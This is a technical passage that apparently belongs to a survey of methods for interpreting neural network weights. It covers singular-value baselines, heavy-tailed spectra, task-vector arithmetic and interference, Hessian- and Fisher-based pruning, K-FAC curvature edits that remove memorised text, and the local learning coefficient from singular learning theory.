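Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with this baseline. Query matrices had many singular values above the band, while attention output matrices were close to random. Some MLP matrices also had singular values below the band. To check whether these outliers mattered, they computed the main directions of the activations entering each matrix. Read directions with singular values outside the band tended to line up with a main activation direction, while those with singular values inside it mostly did not.

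The researchers then sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups and deleted one group at a time from every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth always did great damage, but in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting groups from the middle. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower set of examples, made the small values more important. Removing the smallest tenth from BERT before fine-tuning it to answer yes-or-no questions hardly changed its accuracy, while removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply.

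A matrix can matter to a network even if its spectrum looks random. Staats and colleagues trained one small image classifier normally and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They deleted singular values making up 80% of the total in those two layers. The normal network's accuracy fell from 53.5% to about 50%, while the frozen network's fell from 46% to random guessing, because its later layers had learned to rely on the details of the random matrices. The random baseline can indicate where training has changed a matrix, but researchers must still delete directions to find out which ones the network needs.

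### Heavy-tailed spectra and model quality

Other researchers use the whole distribution of singular values, called the spectrum, to judge how well a model has been trained. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney noticed that the squared singular values of trained matrices often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a random matrix. They described the tail as a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues λ above some cutoff is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. The standard estimate from k eigenvalues above the cutoff is

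α = 1 + k / (sum of log(λ/cutoff)).

With a cutoff of 1, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an α of about 2.0, and the more closely spaced values 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 give about 4.1. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change the estimate, as long as the cutoff scales with the eigenvalues.

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports heavy tails across nearly 7,500 matrices from published models, with almost all exponents between 2 and 5 in well-known image classifiers. According to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), a spectrum typically starts out matching the random baseline, then a few values separate from the rest, and eventually the whole tail spreads out.

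A free program called WeightWatcher computes α for each layer, and its users take the value as a sign of how well the layer was trained. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), a value between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer, a lower value indicates overfitting, and a higher value indicates too little training. Other authors put the upper limit at 6. If α is a reliable measure, anyone with a copy of a model's weights could judge its quality, even when its developer keeps the training data secret.

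*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and three colleagues, 2026) makes the most recent case for predicting model quality from weights alone. It derives a score from a statistical model of training. The score uses only the last layer's weights and, apart from a constant, equals half the logarithm of the eigenvalues' ordinary average divided by their geometric average. For the eigenvalues 45 and 5, these averages are 25 and 15, so the score without the constant is 0.26. Lower scores should mean better models. The rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.71 for a large collection of image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models.

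The language-model results are weaker than they look. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Within a model family, accuracy also tends to rise with size, so any quantity that changes steadily with size would correlate with accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found closer agreement, with correlations above 0.96, when they followed Pythia models through training. But they set one constant in the score using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so that version needs test data. They also report that the score did not work for vision transformers or for image classifiers that randomly switch off activations before the last layer during training.

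The image-classifier result does not directly support heavy tails either. The score is lowest when all the singular values are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. The theoretical argument for heavier tails holds a constant fixed, but the comparison between classifiers adjusts that constant for each model.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested α on 100 small networks they had trained to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. They reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. Resetting any of the three middle layers lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points but often moved α far outside the range from 2 to 6. Replacing any layer with fresh random values reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, yet the resulting values of α looked much the same as those after resetting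 a middle layer.

The researchers repeated the random replacement in two image classifiers and two versions of GPT-2. The correlation between a layer's new α and the model's accuracy was between −0.13 and 0.01. They also trained networks with the singular values fixed, so that only the directions could change. Networks with α held between 2 and 6 did no better than networks with α held between 18 and 20, which reached 90% accuracy.

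These experiments show that a good α is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, but α could still be useful for describing ordinary training. A layer reset to its starting values is untrained, and a high α correctly indicates this, even though the network's accuracy barely changed. The resets are not exact symmetries, because they altered the predicted probabilities, with a KL divergence of about 0.3. The experiment with fixed singular values used only small networks on an easy task.

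The power law itself is doubtful. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied statistical tests to the fully connected layers of several image classifiers and accepted a pure power law for only one layer, in AlexNet. Supporters of α have also become more careful. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses WeightWatcher, acknowledges that some very well-trained models have layers with large exponents and that nobody fully understands why. These results justify using α to look for layers that training has barely changed, but not to certify that a model is good.

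### Adding and subtracting weight differences

A difference between two models can be easier to interpret than either model alone. If θ₀ is the parameter vector of a base model and θ₁ is that of a version fine-tuned on some task, the task vector is

τ = θ₁ − θ₀.

A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, so a weight that changes from 2.0 to 2.3 has an entry of 0.3. Adding the vector to the base model restores the fine-tuned one, and adding half of it gives a model partway between them. Subtracting it from the base model is meant to weaken the skill learned in fine-tuning, and adding two task vectors is meant to combine two skills without further training. These operations work only for models with the same starting point. Two networks trained from different random weights have their neurons in different orders, so subtracting one from the other would compare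 unrelated neurons.

The same arithmetic can target a behaviour, such as flattery, instead of a skill. Cao and colleagues list weight steering, the subject of Fierro and Roger's *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026), among the methods that change specific knowledge or behaviour by editing parameters. To help isolate flattery, we can fine-tune one copy of a model to flatter users and another copy, on similar prompts, to be blunt, then subtract one task vector from the other. Each vector also includes changes unrelated to flattery, such as adapting to the length of the training examples, and the subtraction cancels whatever both copies learned in the same way. Other differences between the two training sets remain, so the result may not be a pure flattery direction.

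*Model Merging* (2026) reports that a task vector's matrix for each layer is close to low-rank, so a few singular directions describe most of it. For an image model with several task vectors, keeping only the main directions reduced their total storage to about that of one task vector and preserved 99% of the accuracy.

### When two differences interfere

Adding two task vectors gives the sum of their effects only if they do not interact. They can interfere, for example, when they change the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (2023) handles this by discarding the smallest changes, choosing the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averaging only the changes with that sign. If the remaining changes to a weight are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4, the positive total is larger, so the merged change is the average of the two positive values, +0.25.

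Two task vectors can interfere even when they change different weights. Let f(x) = w₁w₂x, with both weights equal to 1, so that f(1) = 1. One task vector raises w₁ by 1 and the other raises w₂ by 1. They are perpendicular and have no conflicting signs. Each alone adds 1 to f(1), but together they add 3.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference by its effect on predictions. They fine-tuned language models on tasks such as mathematics, programming and safe answers, and merged the resulting models in pairs. If a token's logit is 1 in the base model, 3 with the programming vector and 0 with the safety vector, then additive effects would give 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 in the merged model. They computed this prediction for every token, converted the predicted logits into probabilities, and measured the distance between these and the merged model's actual probabilities.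 They averaged this distance over 36 combinations of vector strengths, then divided it by the merged model's average distance from the base model over the same combinations.

On programming prompts, interference in a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 2.5% for programming plus mathematics and 8.5% for programming plus safety. A random vector of the same length barely interfered with the programming vector. Interference was highest, at 9.3%, between two programming vectors from separate training runs. Some weight-based measures would suggest the reverse. For example, *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference as disagreement between task vectors, which is zero when they are identical. The two programming vectors probably interfered most because adding similar vectors moves the model twice as far in one direction, where its response is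 no longer linear.

Interference also depended on the input. The gap of six percentage points between the two pairs disappeared on mathematics prompts. On a public set of programming prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It was 12.5 in a chat template that the fine-tuning had not used, but only 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts into the template used for fine-tuning. According to a companion study, the gap shrinks in the fine-tuning template because prompts in that format greatly increase the separate effects of the task vectors, which makes the interaction a smaller share of the total without removing it. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) similarly concludes that the template hides interference that is still present inside the model.

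Zhu and colleagues could predict some interference from experience with other tasks. Before training models on summarisation and translation, they predicted which pairs would interfere more, and all eight comparisons matched their predictions. They could not predict interference for new pairs from the weights, using the angle between two task vectors, their sign conflicts or the overlap of their singular directions. *Model Merging* reports that reducing the overlap of singular directions made merged image models more accurate. Both results can hold, because reducing the overlap may help on average even if the overlap doesn't predict which pair will interfere on which prompts. The study by Zhu and colleagues is limited because it used three training runs per task and mainly measured the first predicted token.

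One remedy for interference is to fine-tune a linear approximation of the network around the base model, an approach from earlier work that *CrossMean* (2026) describes. In an exactly linear model, the combined effect of two parameter changes is always the sum of their separate effects, so the changes do not interfere. An ordinary network behaves this way only for small changes, and one cannot tell from the weights how small they must be.

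### Which directions real inputs use

Which parts of a matrix matter can depend on the data. If every input to the example matrix is a multiple of (1, 1), only the first singular direction matters, and we could delete the second without changing any output. The reverse is true if every input is a multiple of (1, −1). We can't tell from the four weights alone which case we are in.

Earlier layers restrict the inputs that a matrix can receive, so their weights carry some information about those inputs. But the activations also depend on the text, and working out their possible range from the weights of a deep network is impractical. Cao and colleagues give this as a central reason for using activations to choose among the many ways of splitting a matrix. The simplest correction to a singular value multiplies it by the typical size of the input along its read direction, which requires running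 the model on data. This still leaves out how much the final prediction depends on each write direction. Curvature accounts for both the input size and this dependence. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that curvature separated memorised from ordinary text more consistently than singular vectors did.

Analysis that relies on data can also miss directions that are present in the weights. A direction that responds only to a rare phrase, for example, will look unused in any sample of text without that phrase.

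## Curvature and the combined effect of changing several parameters

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. It gives a direct estimate of how the effects of several parameter changes combine.

### The loss near the trained parameters

Let θ be the trained parameter vector and δ a vector of changes to it. Taylor's theorem approximates the new loss as

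L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives. It is zero at a minimum, so that term drops out. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which has one row and one column per parameter. For two parameters, the last term is

½H₁₁δ₁² + ½H₂₂δ₂² + H₁₂δ₁δ₂.

The first two terms are the effects of changing each parameter alone and use only the diagonal of H. The third is the interaction and uses the off-diagonal entry. With more parameters, there is one interaction term for every pair and none for larger groups, so the approximation leaves out any interaction that needs three or more changes at once.

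Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. Each input has an average square of 1, and the product of the two inputs averages 0.9 because they tend to rise and fall together. If the loss is the average squared difference from the neuron's original output, the Hessian has rows (2, 1.8) and (1.8, 2), and changing the weights by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by δ₁² + δ₂² + 1.8δ₁δ₂.

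Deleting the first weight means δ₁ = −1, which raises the loss by 1.0. Deleting both raises it by 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, almost twice the sum of the separate increases. The two weights have similar effects, so raising one can largely compensate for deleting the other. If we delete the first and raise the second by 0.9, the loss rises by 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19.

If the inputs tend to move in opposite directions instead, the off-diagonal entries become −1.8. The two contributions then mostly cancel, and losing both matters little:

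| Change | Off-diagonal 1.8 | Off-diagonal −1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one weight | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Delete one, adjust the other | 0.19 (adjust by +0.9) | 0.19 (adjust by −0.9) |
| Delete both | 3.8 | 0.2 |

The diagonal entries are the same in both columns, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by testing single weights.

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are directions that do not interact with one another. In the first case they are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3.8, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2. Raising both weights changes the output a lot, while raising one and lowering the other changes it little.

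### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Researchers first used these ideas to decide which weights to delete. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored each weight by ½H_kk w_k², the estimated increase in loss from deleting that weight alone. Both weights in the example score 1.0. Their network, which read handwritten postcodes, had about 2,600 parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. They considered that too many to compute, so they computed only the diagonal, which took about as much work as computing the gradient.

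Deleting the lowest-scoring weights first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the scores predicted the increase well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the real loss rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the off-diagonal terms they had ignored and partly to effects beyond second order. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters and keep almost the same performance.

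Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), proposed as an improvement, uses the whole matrix. For each weight, it finds the best adjustment of all the others and scores the weight by the cost that remains:

cost of deleting weight q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq).

In the example, the inverse Hessian has rows (2.63, −2.37) and (−2.37, 2.63). The loss therefore increases by 1/(2 × 2.63) = 0.19, and the other weight changes by 2.37/2.63 = +0.9, as before.

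Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian for every problem they examined. They trained a nine-weight network on XOR, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could not relearn the task after losing either its smallest weight or the weight that Optimal Brain Damage selected. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest, and the network still made no errors. On three standard logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon kept 14 of 58, 15 of 39 and 4 of 39 weights without losing accuracy. These networks were small enough for a computer to invert the Hessian.

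### What pruning methods do now

Language models are too large for that, so many current methods prune one layer at a time. *SparseDecoding* (2026) explains that these methods run sample text through the model, record the inputs X to a weight matrix, and look for a sparse matrix that gives nearly the same outputs on those inputs. The Hessian of the squared error is 2XXᵀ. An off-diagonal entry is large when its two inputs vary together, as in the two-weight example. Every row of the weight matrix shares this Hessian, so a matrix with 4,096 inputs needs only one 4,096 by 4,096 Hessian.

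*SparseGPT* (2023) applied the Surgeon's updates in this form to models with about 175 billion parameters. It removed 50% to 60% of their weights in under 4.5 hours, with little loss of accuracy. To save computation, it works through the columns of each matrix in a fixed order, from left to right. *ROSE* (2026) improves its accuracy by changing that order.

A popular alternative called Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of its input, and does not adjust the weights it keeps. The square of this score is the Optimal Brain Damage score for the layer's squared error, so Wanda uses only the diagonal of the matrix that SparseGPT uses in full. According to *PALS* (2026), Wanda matches SparseGPT in most settings, which suggests that interactions within a layer often matter little when a method removes a moderate share of the weights.

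They matter more when it removes most of them. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, compared several methods on Llama-2 7B, whose perplexity before pruning was 5.47:

| Method | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights first | 50,000 | 110,000 | 48,000 |
| Wanda | 77 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
| SparseGPT | 28 | 119 | 1,369 |
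| ETAPS | 11.0 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

Wanda and SparseGPT used equally small samples of text, so the gap between them is a reasonable measure of what the off-diagonal entries add. ETAPS, the method Randrianantenaina and colleagues propose, computes no off-diagonal entries. It removes weights in 32 stages, trains a small share of the remaining weights between stages, and rescores every weight before each removal. The training compensates for the removed weights, and the new scores reflect the effects of earlier removals. ETAPS also uses far more text than the other methods in the table, so its lead isn't due to gradual removal alone. Even with ETAPS, removing 70% of the weights lowered the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 60% to 49%.

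### The Fisher information matrix

Keeping each layer's outputs close to their old values is only a rough way to preserve the model's predictions. The Fisher information matrix measures the effect on the predictions themselves. To compute it, we run the model on an input x, draw a next token y from the model's own probabilities, and take the gradient s of log p(y|x) with respect to all the parameters. The Fisher matrix is the average of ssᵀ over many draws:

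F = E[ssᵀ].

For a small change δ, the KL divergence between the trained and changed models' predictions is about ½δᵀFδ.

In the earlier example of two possible tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, suppose the only parameter is the first token's logit. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.2 if we draw the first token and −0.8 if we draw the second, so F = 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Lowering the logit by 0.98 changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The estimated divergence is ½ × 0.16 × 0.98² = 0.077, and the exact divergence is 0.092, so the estimate is about 16% too low for a change of this size.

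The Fisher matrix equals the Hessian that the loss would have if the model's own predictions had generated the text. It matches the actual Hessian if the model's probabilities match how often each token really comes next. Otherwise, the actual Hessian has an extra term that depends on the prediction errors. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) points out that in ReLU networks this term is zero within a layer but can be nonzero between layers. The Fisher matrix may therefore leave out some of the interaction between layers.

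The Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues, whereas a Hessian can have them when training stops short of a minimum. *Under the Influence* (2026) gives this as one reason for replacing the Hessian. *MOONSHOT* (2026) notes that some pruning methods use the empirical Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the actual next tokens instead of tokens drawn from the model, so it doesn't generally equal the curvature of the KL divergence.

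### Why the full matrix is too large, and how K-FAC shrinks it

The Fisher matrix, like any table with an entry for every pair of parameters, is too large to store. For Braun and colleagues' small language model, it would take about 18,000 terabytes. The part for a single 768-by-3,072 MLP matrix would take 22 terabytes.

We can test a particular change δ without storing the matrix F, because δᵀFδ is the average squared dot product of δ with the gradient s. We can calculate this directly, even when δ spans several layers. The matrix's size is an obstacle when we don't know which changes to test and want to sort all possible directions by curvature.

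Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, makes this sorting possible. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, developed it to speed up training. The version that interpretability researchers use takes these steps:

1. Keep only the entries that link two weights in the same matrix, and treat entries that link different matrices as zero.
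2. For each token, record the activations a entering the matrix and the gradient g with respect to its outputs. The weight from input j to output i has the gradient g_i a_j, so the gradient for the whole matrix is the rank-one matrix gaᵀ.
3. The Fisher entry for the weights W_ij and W_kl is then the average of (g_i g_k)(a_j a_l).
4. Replace the average of this product by the product of two averages. If A is the average of aaᵀ and G is the average of ggᵀ, the entry becomes G_ik A_jl.

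In symbols, the result is F ≈ G ⊗ A, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. For the MLP matrix above, A and G together have 10 million entries and take up 40 megabytes.

The eigenvectors of this approximation can be built from those of A and G. If v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, and u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, then the rank-one matrix u_i v_jᵀ is an eigenvector of the approximation with curvature λ_i μ_j. This matrix maps inputs along v_j to outputs along u_i, so its curvature is high when the inputs are often large along v_j and the predictions are sensitive to changes along u_i.

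In the two-weight example, A has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If the neuron were part of a matrix with two outputs, and G had eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four directions would have curvatures of 7.6, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

Step 4 is accurate only if the size of the activations is unrelated to the size of the gradients. Suppose a single weight has activation a and gradient g, and there are two equally common inputs. If a and g are both 2 on the first input and both 0 on the second, the true average of g²a² is 8. If a is 2 only on the first and g is 2 only on the second, and both are otherwise 0, the true average is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average of g² by the average of a², which gives 2 × 2 = 4 in both cases. Martens and Grosse acknowledge that this is a major approximation and unlikely to be exact in any realistic setting, but they found that it captured the coarse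 structure of the true matrix in a small digit classifier.

### Why memorised text is sharp alone and flat on average

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire used K-FAC to look for the weights that let a model recite its training data. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, so a small change to the relevant weights breaks the recitation and makes the loss on that example jump. One might therefore expect memorisation to use the directions with the highest curvature.

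Averaging curvature over many examples can reverse which of two directions is sharper. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each through its own direction in parameter space. Each direction has a curvature of 100 on its own passage and zero on the others. Another direction supports grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every passage. On any one passage, the direction used to memorise it is 100 times as sharp as the grammar direction. Averaged over all 1,000 passages, that direction's curvature is 0.1, a tenth of the grammar direction's.

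When curvature is averaged over many examples, a direction that is sharp for one example is diluted by all the examples that don't use it. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* explains that a direction is flat when changing it affects the loss on very few examples. This is more accurate than Merullo and colleagues' statement that the sharp directions of different examples largely cancel. Strictly, they cannot cancel, because Fisher curvature is never negative.

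The researchers tested this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. They searched that data for passages where the model, given 64 tokens, predicted the next 48 exactly. They estimated A and G for the model's MLP matrices by running about 20 million tokens of training text through it. They then compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activated different groups of directions.

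At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text. The tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Across the groups in between, the response to ordinary text rose steadily with curvature. These differences are modest, so memorised and ordinary text share most directions.

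### Removing the flat directions

The editing algorithm deletes the flat directions from a weight matrix W:

1. Compute A and G from the sample text and find their eigenvectors.
2. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j says how much of each direction W contains.
3. Sort the pieces by curvature, λ_i μ_j, and keep them from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature.
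4. Set every other C_ij to zero and rebuild W.

With the four curvatures above, which add up to 10, a share of 60% would keep only the first piece and a share of 90% would keep the first two.

The ranking does not depend on C_ij, whereas Optimal Brain Damage would multiply the curvature by the square of C_ij to estimate how much each deletion would increase the loss. The edit therefore removes a flat direction even if W contains a lot of it, which suits the aim of removing narrow patterns and not only unused ones.

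In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They compared the result with two other edits. One, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to delete from a list of passages to forget. The other deletes singular directions. The table gives the share of memorised passages that each version still recited exactly, and its perplexity on ordinary text:

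| Version | Passages from the training data | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet had trained on similar passages but not on quotations, and it suppressed the quotations much less. The curvature edit generalised well to the quotations, which supports the idea that memorised texts share a region of the curvature spectrum. But the singular-value edit did about as well in this model, so the result is weak evidence for curvature in particular. The curvature edit's advantage was clearer in the one-billion-parameter version, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

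All three edits raised perplexity by about a fifth. The curvature edit computes its directions without a list of memorised passages, but the researchers used one to choose the layers and the share of curvature to keep. The edited model also still continued the famous opening of the US Constitution word for word, perhaps because that text is common enough to give its directions more curvature.

The vision experiment gives stronger support. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers with 86 million parameters to classify photographs and gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorising them. They edited the first and last MLP blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of the random labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0%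 to 71.7%. Deleting singular directions removed as many random labels, but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%) and barely improved accuracy on new images (67.8%).

### What else the edit damaged

The edit also weakened some of the language model's other abilities. The researchers grouped their tests by type and compared the edited model's accuracy with the original's:

| Type of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
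|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, and much of the drop seems to come from arithmetic errors. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, down to the final sum of 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the answer as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on expressions built from "and", "or" and "not", but fell from 70.8% to 62.4% on a reasoning task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

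The model lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. It lost 78% of its original accuracy on who runs a given company, but little on common relations such as a country's largest city. This fits the dilution argument, since few passages in the sample would depend on any particular rare fact.

BalancedSubnet harmed these abilities much less, keeping 61.0% accuracy on the word problems. The curvature edit therefore removes more recitation of unlisted text, but it also does more damage to arithmetic and factual knowledge.

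A flat direction is one that little of the sample text depends on. It may store a passage, support a specialised skill or do nothing. The results therefore do not show that the model memorises answers to arithmetic problems. Merullo and colleagues say that the flat directions could equally contain precise mechanisms used only for arithmetic.

### Curvature depends on the data

If the sample had contained more arithmetic, the directions that arithmetic uses would probably have had higher curvature, and the edit might have spared them. In *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated K-FAC for a pretrained language model from a few dozen examples of each of several tasks. The main directions overlapped more for related tasks and were closer to perpendicular for unrelated ones. A model's sharp and flat directions therefore depend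 on the inputs used to measure curvature.

One response is to choose the data deliberately. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolate a chosen memory by comparing the activations from target inputs, such as pictures of cats, with those from reference inputs. Suppose the squared activations along some input direction add up to 3 for the cats and 1 for the reference inputs. The method then assigns three quarters of the weights' action along that direction to the cat memory. Subtracting this memory from an image classifier sharply lowered its accuracy on the chosen class and largely preserved its accuracy on the others. Unlike the curvature edit, this method requires examples of what to remove.

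### Errors inside K-FAC and what later work corrects

Hong and colleagues measured which of K-FAC's approximations most reduces the accuracy of influence functions, which use the inverse of the Hessian to estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training example were missing. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, more accurate curvature consistently gave better estimates. Most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, the products λ_i μ_j.

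EK-FAC, an extension of K-FAC, corrects these eigenvalues. It keeps the directions u_i v_jᵀ but measures the curvature along each one as the average of (u_i·g)²(v_j·a)² over the data. In the single-weight example, this gives the correct values of 8 and 0, where K-FAC gives 4 for both. EK-FAC does not correct the directions, and it still leaves out interactions between layers.

Those missing entries measure how similarly two layers' weights affect the model's outputs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes a method that refines the EK-FAC estimate step by step, removing the error from treating layers as independent. The method works on one chosen vector at a time, so it does not produce a sorted list of directions that span several layers. Researchers who want a sorted list still have to analyse each matrix separately.

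Comparing directions from different layers is also risky. *LSVD* (2026) warns that K-FAC may overestimate the curvature of one layer and underestimate that of another, which would distort any ranking that mixes them. Merullo and colleagues avoided this by applying their threshold to each matrix separately, but they edited only MLP matrices. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the same restriction, arguing that the query, key and value matrices of an attention head do not form the simple stack of linear maps that K-FAC requires. So there is little evidence so far about flat directions in attention.

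Curvature may also be a poor guide to which pieces of a network belong together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested ways of grouping rank-one pieces of small networks with known mechanisms. Grouping pieces that are needed on the same inputs recovered those mechanisms better than grouping them by Fisher similarity. This is a single experiment, but Mayner had expected the opposite result.

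Even with these corrections, the estimate is still local and quadratic, so it suits small changes, such as single training steps. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* uses it to study why further training on the original data so easily undoes fine-tuning. In a model with 70 million parameters, the curvature term mattered more when a larger share of the fine-tuning mix was new data. Deleting a weight or a whole direction is a much larger change, and the estimate can fail once many deletions add up, as it did for the postcode network. Moving far along a direction with zero curvature may also raise the loss, because terms beyond second order dominate there.

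## Degeneracy and the directions in which parameters move freely

Along a direction with zero curvature, the loss may be completely flat, or it may rise slowly at first and then faster, as u⁴ does. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, distinguishes these cases by measuring how many nearby parameter settings are almost as good as the trained one.

### Regular and singular models

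Classical statistics mostly concerns regular models. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher information matrix has only positive eigenvalues at every setting. A straight line fitted to data points is an example, because changing its slope or height always changes its predictions. Near the best setting of a regular model, the loss rises quadratically in every direction, like a bowl.

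A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular because of symmetries such as mixing an attention head's coordinates. These symmetries exist almost everywhere in parameter space, but other freedoms exist only at some parameter settings. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which cancels the activation it multiplies, so the weights that produce this activation can take any values. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore have different amounts of freedom, or degeneracy, depending on what they learned.

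### How the volume of good settings shrinks

Take a small ball around the trained parameters θ, and consider all the settings in it whose loss is at most ε above the loss at θ. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity m is a whole number, and the logarithm disappears when m is 1. Watanabe found this law for the whole parameter space, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of one trained network.

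Let u and v be changes to two parameters. If the loss rises by u² + v², the settings that raise it by at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, so λ is 1, and dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100. If the loss rises by (u + v)² instead, these settings form a strip along the line u + v = 0. The ball fixes the strip's length, and its width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, and dividing ε by 100 divides the area by only 10.

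A direction along which the loss rises as u⁴ adds 1/4 to λ, because the allowed distance is proportional to the fourth root of ε. More complicated cases arise when the set of perfect settings crosses itself, as it does for the earlier network f(x) = w₁w₂x when the correct output is always zero. The loss is then proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. At the centre of the cross, λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

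| Rise in loss | Rank of the Hessian | LLC | Area after cutting ε a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 | 1 | 100 times smaller |
| u² + v⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | about 32 times smaller |
| (u + v)² | 1 | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |
| u²v² | 0 | 1/2 | slightly less than 10 times smaller |
| u²v⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | about 3 times smaller |

The LLC differs from the parameter count, which is two in all five cases, and from the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. The losses u² + v⁴ and (u + v)² have Hessians of the same rank but different LLCs, because the LLC depends on whether the remaining direction rises as v⁴ or is completely flat, and the rank does not.

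In a regular model, the LLC is half the number of parameters, and in a singular one it is at most that. Twice the LLC can therefore be used as an effective number of parameters. For the 67-million-parameter model of Braun and colleagues, the upper limit on the LLC is about 33.5 million. The freedom in the model's value and output matrices lowers this limit by 196,608, or less than 1%. A much larger reduction would have to come from other symmetries or from what the network learned.

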